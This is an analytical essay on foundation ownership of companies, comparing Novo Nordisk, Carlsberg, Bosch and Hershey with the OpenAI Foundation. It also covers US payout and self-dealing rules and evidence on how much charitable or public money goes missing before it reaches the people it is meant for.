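The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave away a record 11.8 billion kroner (about $1.8 billion) in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The board has to hold back some income so that the foundation can buy shares when its companies raise capital, which keeps g low. Novo Holdings had about €142 billion of assets at the end of 2024, and BioSpace reports that they fell 34% in 2025, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped. The year's giving was therefore about 1.7% of what remained, while American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their investments a year. But the Danish foundation's caution let it raise its grants in a year when it lost about a third of its wealth.

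### Replacing Novo Nordisk's board

In 2025 the foundation used its votes to replace most of Novo Nordisk's directors. The company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the foundation could not agree on new directors. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, but the foundation wanted much bigger changes.

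On 14 November seven directors stepped down, including the chair, Helge Lund. The employees' representatives and Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, remained on the board. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016, became the company's chair. He said he would stay for two to three years, and BioSpace reports that he told investors the foundation did not want to be so closely involved in the long run.

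The leadership change at Novo Nordisk took 24 days, and shareholders other than its foundation, who owned 72% of the shares, could not have stopped it. OpenAI's nonprofit also had the legal power to change the company's leadership in 2023, but OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Novo Nordisk's employees had much less reason to resist because the foundation was trying to restore the company's commercial success.

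Majken Schultz, chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, said in an interview that the affair had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She thinks a foundation should tell the company's board about any red lines in advance. Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned that international investors may now think less of Danish foundations that own listed companies. Because Sørensen holds both jobs, the person who should judge Novo Nordisk's board on the foundation's behalf also leads that board. OpenAI has the same problem, because most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

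### How Carlsberg and Bosch grew

The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still controls Carlsberg. For decades its deed required it to own at least 51% of the company's shares, so Carlsberg could not raise much money by selling new shares unless the foundation bought about half of them. In 2007 the foundation obtained permission to reduce its stake to a quarter of the shares as long as it kept 51% of the votes, which let Carlsberg raise more money from outsiders. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control but gave up part of its claim on future profits.

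Bosch, the German engineering company, avoided outside shareholders. Fried and Reiter note that a charitable foundation owns about 94% of its equity but has no votes. A separate trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the rest. So the people who decide how much Bosch pays its managers or suppliers don't receive the dividends, and the foundation, which does, can't overrule them. Anthropic makes a similar split on a much smaller scale, with non-voting shares in its Public Benefit Fund and a trust that elects directors. Bosch's design lets engineers plan for decades without pressure from shareholders. But the foundation could do little if the trust chose to keep dividends low, and Bosch has to fund its growth mostly from profits and loans.

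### Survival, debt and profits

Carlsberg, Bosch and Novo Nordisk are famous partly because they succeeded, so they may not be typical of foundation-owned companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) used Denmark's official register to find companies under foundation control. They excluded financial firms and very small ones, and followed the remaining 394 from 2003 to 2012. They compared these with every other Danish limited company above the same minimum size, about 50,000 in any year.

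| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond age 40 | 30% | 10% |
| Companies alive at 30 that had gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |

The last row works out to a loss of about 1.2% of foundation-owned companies a year, compared with 5.2% of the others. Foundation-owned companies also changed managers less often and relied less on debt. They were much bigger than the rest, so Thomsen and colleagues repeated their comparisons with large companies and with family firms. The survival advantage remained, but the gap in equity shrank from 11 percentage points to 8 and 6, respectively. In regressions, foundation-owned companies and family firms did not clearly differ in how often they closed or merged.

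These numbers don't show that a foundation makes a company last longer. Founders typically give a company away about 30 years after starting it, so a business that failed after ten years would usually not be counted as foundation-owned. Counting only from age 30 reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because a company given away in its fiftieth year must have survived until then. Founders may also choose a foundation because their company is already stable and careful with money. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that causation could partly run in that direction.

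In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) found that listed companies owned by foundations were more profitable than similar companies around the world from 2001 to 2020. Economists had expected them to be less profitable, because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when profits rise. The study counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes, and matched each one with companies of similar size in the same industry. The main sample had 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned. The foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, and the others earned 10%. After adjustment for differences such as debt and growth, the gap was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points. Investors also valued foundation-owned companies more highly relative to their assets,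 and companies under charitable foundations did at least as well as those under foundations that support a family.

Schröder and Thomsen argue that selection can't explain much of this, because the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average and no founder can see that far ahead. But a company that did badly for 44 years would often have gone bankrupt or left the stock market, and so be missing from the sample. Several Danish foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research, so it would be valuable for researchers with other funding to repeat it. In Germany, however, foundation-owned companies had slightly weaker profits than comparable firms.

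The studies didn't measure tunneling directly. But if insiders had been draining these companies on a large scale, the companies' reported profits should have been lower than their competitors', and in the international sample they were higher.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and his wife, Catherine, set up a trust for a school for orphans in 1909. In 1918 he gave the trust most of his fortune, including control of his company. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they might sell their controlling stake. Education Week (2002) reported that they said they had a duty to diversify, and the school did depend heavily on one company. The gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion for Hershey, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes together offered more than $10 billion.

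Alumni and townspeople objected, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a local judge to intervene. On 4 September the judge, Warren Morgan, barred the trustees from committing to a sale. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania upheld the order two weeks later, and its opinion, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), gives his reasoning. The trust held 77% of the votes, and its officers had told his court in 1999 that it already had more income than the school needed. Pennsylvania had not required trusts like this one to diversify, and nobody had explained why the trustees could not sell some shares and keep control. A buyer would probably cut jobs in the town Hershey had built, and no court could reverse a completed sale.

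The trustees then settled with the attorney general and voted against selling, Komoroski writes in a law journal. In October, Morgan ordered them to tell the attorney general promptly if they ever planned to sell control again, according to *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* in Convenience Store News.

The court may not have protected the right people. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in a 2008 study of Hershey's share price, estimated that abandoning the sale cost the trust about $850 million. That money belonged to a school for poor children, while the main beneficiaries of blocking the sale were workers and residents. But Hershey's shares did well afterwards. Wrigley had offered $89 a share, or $44.50 after adjusting for a later share split, and in 2016 the food company Mondelez offered $107. The later offer was 2.4 times as high, and the American stock market rose by about the same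 proportion over those years. Leaving dividends aside, the trust did roughly as well as it would have with a diversified portfolio, but took much more risk.

### Disputes over the trustees' conduct

Foundation ownership did more to protect Hershey from buyers than to protect the trust that controls it from the trust's own board. In 2006 the trust paid $12 million for a golf course, reportedly two to three times its appraised value, to investors including the chocolate company's chief executive. Some trustees also sat on the boards of the chocolate company or the trust's hotel and amusement business and collected fees from each. The attorney general's office ended an investigation in 2013 without finding that anyone had broken the law, but the trust accepted limits on pay and stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

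The trouble continued in 2016, when the trust dismissed an executive who had pleaded guilty to fraud connected with campaign contributions, and then its chief compliance officer, whose letter about feuds on the board had leaked (Fortune, 2016). That July the trustees reached an agreement with the attorney general under which several long-serving members would leave and future members would serve at most ten years. The attorney general, Kathleen Kane, was facing criminal charges at the time.

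An association of the school's former pupils persuaded the attorney general to require reforms in 2002, but the trustees later negotiated a looser agreement. Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust* describes how the association sued to restore the original agreement and a trial court ruled that it had no right to sue. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court agreed in 2006. This left enforcement to the attorney general, whose office had already agreed to relax the reforms.

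### What Denmark and the United States require

Denmark lets foundations control companies, and its Business Authority supervises the foundations. A foundation's board needs official permission to change its deed, as the Carlsberg Foundation did in 2007, and to take extraordinary steps that could endanger its purpose. The authority can reduce excessive pay for board members and remove members who neglect their duties. It doesn't judge ordinary business decisions, so it would not tell Novo Nordisk what to pay a supplier. The permission requirement still matters a great deal for a mission lock. The OpenAI Foundation's board, by contrast, can give up its control of the company after notifying California, whose attorney general would have to go to court to stop it.

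The United States took the opposite approach in 1969. Congress had found that wealthy families were using foundations to avoid tax and keep control of their companies while giving little to charity. It added two rules for private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company:

- Section 4941 of the tax code bans most deals between a foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. If a foundation's founder sells it a $1 million office at a discount, the founder owes $100,000 for each year until the deal is undone, and then $2 million if it never is. Reasonable pay for personal services is allowed.
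- Section 4943 normally limits a foundation and its insiders together to 20% of a company's voting shares. A foundation that receives more as a gift generally has five years to sell the excess, and the tax authority can allow another five.

Because of the ban on self-dealing, courts do not have to decide whether a price was fair, which is the hardest thing to prove in most tunneling cases. The ban would still miss some insider deals at an AI developer. Another company counts as an insider only if the foundation's insiders own more than 35% of it, so a director's small stake in a chip supplier would not trigger the ban.

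The limit on holdings stops a founder from using a foundation to keep control, but it also prevents Americans from copying Novo Nordisk's ownership structure. Hershey's trust is exempt because the tax code treats a school differently from a private foundation. Newman's Own, the actor Paul Newman's food company, needed a change in the law. Newman left the whole company to his foundation when he died in 2008, and the foundation had until November 2018 to sell most of it. In February 2018 Congress created an exception for a foundation that owns all of a company's voting shares and didn't buy them. The company must pay all its net operating income to the foundation. The foundation must be independent, which includes having a majority of directors who are neither directors or officers of the company nor members of the donor's family.

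An AI developer that needs outside shareholders can't use this exception, but the exception's independence test would be worth borrowing. The OpenAI Foundation would fail that test because its board overlaps so heavily with the company's. The Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity, so the rules for private foundations don't apply to it. If they did, its 26% stake would exceed the limit.

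The rules could affect the pledge by Anthropic's founders. If all seven put the shares they have promised into a single private foundation, it would own about 8% of the company. Because the founders control more than 20% of the votes, the foundation would probably have to sell down to 2% within five to ten years. Seven unconnected foundations with about 1.1% each could keep their shares.

### Missions that rarely conflict with profit

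Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure anyone about OpenAI. Hershey's trustees have a duty to bring in money for the school, and the chocolate company's directors must put stockholders first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's deed gives it the aim of providing a stable basis for its companies, which it can do by keeping control. Its other aims are to support medical research, diabetes hospitals and other scientific and social causes, all of which need dividends. Other investors in both companies therefore want much the same thing as the foundations that control them. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, might require it to give up a very profitable model, and its investors would lose money.

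The objection is convincing on safety. Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board to improve the business, so its success is weak evidence that a foundation could make a company withdraw a dangerous product that was selling well.

It is much weaker when the question is who gets the money. If OpenAI overpays a supplier or its executives, the Foundation loses along with every other shareholder, just as Novo Nordisk's foundation would. Both foundations have a reason to object, and they would have to resist insiders rather than investors. Fried and Reiter themselves point out that the directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards would have less money to give away if they sacrificed profits.

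Hershey also shows that money and purpose can conflict at an ordinary company. In 2002 the trustees sought the best price for the company, although Morgan thought Milton Hershey might have wanted the trust to keep it in his town. An attorney general and a judge had to stop them.

A bigger difference between these companies and AI developers is how much outside capital they need. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from profits. Most Danish founders gave their shares away after their companies had reached that point. OpenAI had its nonprofit from the start, and its business has had to sell most of its equity to pay for computing power.

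## Losses between a public-purpose fund and the people it is meant for

A foundation can keep its stake for a century, collect fair dividends and still help few people. It may hold on to the money, which lowers g in the chain from revenue to the public, or someone may take the money on the way, which raises f.

### The 5% rule and the bodies that escape it

The U.S. Code requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% of the value of their assets each year, with some adjustments, leaving out assets they use directly in their charitable work. A foundation with $1 billion of investments has to pay out around $50 million. If it pays only $20 million, it owes a tax of 30% on the missing $30 million for each year the shortfall lasts, as the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* explains. If it still hasn't caught up 90 days after a notice from the tax authority, it owes another 100%.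 The rule lets a foundation set money aside for up to 60 months for a major project, and count any excess from one year towards the next five.

The 5% payout rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge whether a foundation is giving too little. But it covers only some charitable money. Operating foundations, which mostly run their own programs, are exempt from the payout tax, and public charities have no minimum. The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund either. A 5% minimum would require that fund to pay out about $3.7 billion a year at its late November value.

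The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, not a private foundation. A charity can qualify if at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit reported $7.7 million in gifts out of $8.9 million in total support since 2020, or 86.75%. The test ignores shares that a charity hasn't sold and any gain from selling them. So less than $8 million in donations was enough to exempt the foundation, which now holds about $167 billion, from the payout rule for private foundations.

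In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Ellen Aprill of UCLA explains why the Foundation kept its public charity status after the 2025 reorganization. Keeping it may take some effort. Interest counts as investment support, so if the Foundation sold $1 billion of shares and earned 4% on the cash, one year's interest would cut the public share of its support from 87% to about 16%. It could then look for new donors or try to qualify in another way. If it failed, it would face private foundations' 5% payout rule and limit on business holdings, and might have to sell most of its stake in OpenAI.

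### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The nonprofit was quite generous when it was small, giving away $7.6 million in 2024, about a third of what it had at the start of the year. Nearly all of its 2025 giving went to 208 community organizations in one $40.5 million round. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described the round as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date.

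Five percent of the Foundation's year-end holdings would have been about $8.4 billion, roughly 200 times what it gave. But even a private foundation has until the end of the following year to pay, so the record for 2026 is a better guide. In March, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, said that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. These are its main announcements since then:

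| Program | Amount | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research (April) | Over $100 million | Completing grants to six institutions |
| Jobs and the economy (spring) | $250 million | Initial commitment |
| AI resilience (June) | Over $130 million | Completing grants, not yet paid |
| Community organizations (June and October) | $59.5 million | Recipients chosen |
| Health datasets (September) | Over $125 million | First group of grants |

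*AI for Alzheimer's* (Trefethen, 2026) gives the Alzheimer's figure, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives the dataset figure. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports the sums for jobs and AI resilience.

Together these come to about $665 million, or 0.4% of the Foundation's holdings. Some of the money has arrived. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports that a cancer center in North Carolina had received $40 million to make personalized cancer vaccines more effective. That grant is probably part of the dataset program, which the Foundation announced on the same day. Altman signed the nonprofit's 2024 return in November 2025, so on that schedule the total paid in 2026 won't appear until late 2027.

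The $25 billion commitment still has no deadline. The Foundation would need 25 years to meet it at $1 billion a year, or about three years if it spent 5% of its present holdings each year.

### Hoarding or patience

Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organization with OpenAI's resources, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI's own advisory commission had recommended significantly increasing its nonprofit's resources, according to Fortune (2026). Catherine Bracy of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" regardless of whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion.

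The best evidence against that charge is how the first grants worked. PICO California, a member of the coalition, received $450,000 after a fairly light application, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities. It said it would stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more. The Foundation also lets grantees choose any AI product or none, which matters because a nonprofit that spent its grant on ChatGPT subscriptions would send charitable money back to OpenAI.

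The Foundation has some reasons to delay its giving. If OpenAI's shares grow by 15% a year, $1 billion of them will be worth about $4 billion in ten years, so giving now is better only if a dollar does more than four times as much good today. That might be true of grants that prepare for dangerous AI, since they would be of little use after an accident. The Foundation is also new to grant-making on this scale. In June it still had no executive director, and a small staff trying to spend $8 billion in a year would probably waste a lot of it.

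Shares in a private company are hard to sell, as defenders can point out, but the staff share sale of October 2025 showed that there are buyers for large amounts. The Foundation could also sell shares without giving the money away at once. Its wealth depends almost entirely on OpenAI, and EconoTimes reports that the company's annualized revenue was flat at about $50 billion in the two months to the end of November and that its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its own projections. The coalition wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations fall. Caution is a reason to give slowly, but not to keep everything in OpenAI shares.

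### How much goes missing on the way

Economists have measured losses in transit mainly in government programs and foreign aid, usually by comparing what the paying office recorded with what the recipients got.

*Local Capture* (2004), by Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson, measured how much of a government grant reached Ugandan primary schools. The central government allocated each school a fixed amount per pupil for costs other than wages and sent the money through district offices. A survey of 250 schools found that on average only 13% of it arrived between 1991 and 1995. Most schools received nothing, and district officials and politicians kept the bulk of the money. Schools in richer areas got more of their entitlement because they could bargain harder.

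In *Corruption and the Costs of Redistribution* (2006), Benjamin Olken studied an Indonesian program that sold cheap rice to poor households. Olken compared the government's delivery records with a household survey and estimated that at least 18% of the rice had disappeared. Together with the economic harm caused by the taxes that pay for such a program, this loss may have been enough to cancel out the program's benefits, by Olken's estimate.

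*Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (2022), by Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers, uses bank records to look for stolen aid in 22 countries that depended heavily on aid between 1990 and 2010. In the quarters when the World Bank paid out money to a country, its residents' deposits rose sharply in financial centers known for secrecy, such as Switzerland, but not in other centers. The increase equaled about 7.5% of the aid. The records don't show who owned the accounts, and some of the deposits may have belonged to contractors who had earned the money honestly. But the figure also leaves out stolen money that stayed in the country or went into property.

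These losses range from 7.5% to 87%, so none is a good forecast of f for an AI developer's fund. Much of the OpenAI Foundation's money has gone to American nonprofits and universities, which file accounts and face far more scrutiny than a Ugandan district office did in 1993. But a fund meant to help all of humanity would send much of its money to places where losses have been high.

### What reduced the losses

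After the Ugandan survey, the government began using newspapers to publish the sums it sent to each district, and schools had to post notices of what they received. By 2001, about 80% of the money was reaching schools. In *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (2005), Reinikka and Svensson found that losses fell more at schools closer to a newspaper outlet, which suggests that the publicity itself helped.

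Paul Hubbard of the Center for Global Development objected in 2007 that Uganda had made several other school finance reforms at the same time. He also calculated that the total amount lost fell by only about 12%, because the program had grown so much. That weakens the claim that officials became more honest, but the schools still received most of a much bigger sum.

Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues (2018) provide cleaner evidence from an experiment they ran with the Indonesian government on the successor to the rice program that Olken had studied. In randomly chosen villages, the government mailed cards to eligible households telling them what they were entitled to. Those households received 26% more subsidy than eligible households elsewhere, and ineligible households lost nothing, so the gain came from reduced leakage. The cards gave people something to show a village official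 when they argued about their share.

Paying people directly can also help. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, reports an experiment that randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh, with 19 million people, began using biometric payment cards. Recipients of public-works wages and pensions confirmed their identity with a fingerprint and collected their money in the village. After two years only about half of the payments used the new system, but the share of wages that went missing was about 13 percentage points lower than the 31% in the other subdistricts. Workers' earnings from the program rose 24% while the government spent no more.

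The same researchers found a serious drawback to strict identity checks, which can also keep benefits from the people they are meant for. When Jharkhand, another Indian state, began to require biometric checks for subsidized food, the checks alone did not reduce leakage, and people who had not previously linked an ID to their ration card received 10% less food. The state later used the new records to cut its deliveries to shops. Leakage fell sharply at the same time, but many genuine recipients also lost food.

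Outside audits have helped where recipients can't easily tell what is missing. In a separate study of about 600 Indonesian villages building roads, Olken (2007) had engineers dig up samples of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. Telling villages that a government audit was certain, when the usual chance was 4%, cut unexplained spending by about 8 percentage points, but project leaders hired more of their relatives when they expected an audit. Inviting more villagers to project meetings had little effect on average.

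American charities already list each larger grant and its recipient in their tax returns, a slower version of Uganda's newspaper notices. These lists would expose an invented grantee, but a foundation needs audits or published results to show whether a cancer center spent $40 million well.

### The Bishop Estate

Losses can also happen inside the fund. Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a Hawaiian princess who died in 1884, left most of her land to a trust to run schools for Hawaiian children. By the 1990s the Bishop Estate was worth billions of dollars and was the largest private landowner in Hawaii. Its five trustees each took about $800,000 to $1 million a year, and several were politicians. Under her will, the justices of Hawaii's supreme court chose the trustees, so they might have to hear cases against people they had appointed.

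In May 1997 students, parents and alumni marched against the trustees. That August a federal judge, a retired state judge, a priest, a former principal and a law professor published an essay, "Broken Trust", in a Honolulu newspaper, and the governor asked the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. Trustees had invested their own money in a gas venture alongside the estate's, which gave them a personal reason to keep putting the schools' money into it.

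Colbert Matsumoto, a lawyer the probate court appointed to examine the accounts, reported that the trustees had also moved about $350 million of unspent income into the estate's capital. The five trustees, each paid $900,000 a year, would have needed nearly 80 years to collect that much. The schools therefore lost much more because income went unspent than because the trustees' pay was high, although the pay caused more outrage. The $350 million still belonged to the estate and could help later pupils, but children who were of school age in the meantime got nothing from it.

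Removing the trustees was difficult. In April 1999 the state senate refused to confirm Bronster for another term. But the IRS had threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left, and in May state judges removed four of them and accepted the fifth's resignation. The estate survived with its wealth largely intact. The probate court now chooses the trustees, who earn far less than their predecessors did, and a chief executive runs the schools.

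A single official might not have been enough, since politicians could get rid of the attorney general but had no power over the IRS. The pupils and their families also mattered, because they were a known group with a clear idea of what the estate was supposed to do for them, and they began to protest before any official acted.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings, but it can't spend the principal unless voters approve. Since 1982 the state has used some of those earnings to pay an equal yearly dividend to nearly every resident who applies, including children. The money doesn't pass through grantees or local offices, and each recipient knows how much everyone else got.

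This has made the dividend very popular. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings for the state budget. But the constitution doesn't guarantee a dividend. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. State legislators sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court held that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like other spending, even though a statute sets its formula.

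Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full dividend, but legislators have mostly approved less. In 2025 they paid $1,000, while the formula would have given about $3,800. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it was worth more than three times as much after inflation. The money that residents didn't receive paid for schools and other services, so, unlike the Bishop trustees' excess pay, it wasn't lost to the public. Alaskans could also see the cut, object to it and vote on it, but that did not protect the payment when the state had other uses for the money.

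Since 2018 Alaska has also limited what the state takes from the fund each year to about 5% of its average value. The limit guards against legislators who may prefer to spend the money before future residents can benefit. American private foundations have to pay out at least about 5% a year, which guards against trustees who may prefer to keep the money.

Alaska can pay people directly because it has about 740,000 residents and a fund of more than $80 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would come to about $20 for each person in the world. A 5% annual payout would be about $8.4 billion, or $1 per person, and sending each payment would probably cost more than a dollar. The same $8.4 billion could instead pay $1,000 a year each to more than eight million people. Choosing the recipients would be contentious, but they would know if their money didn't arrive.
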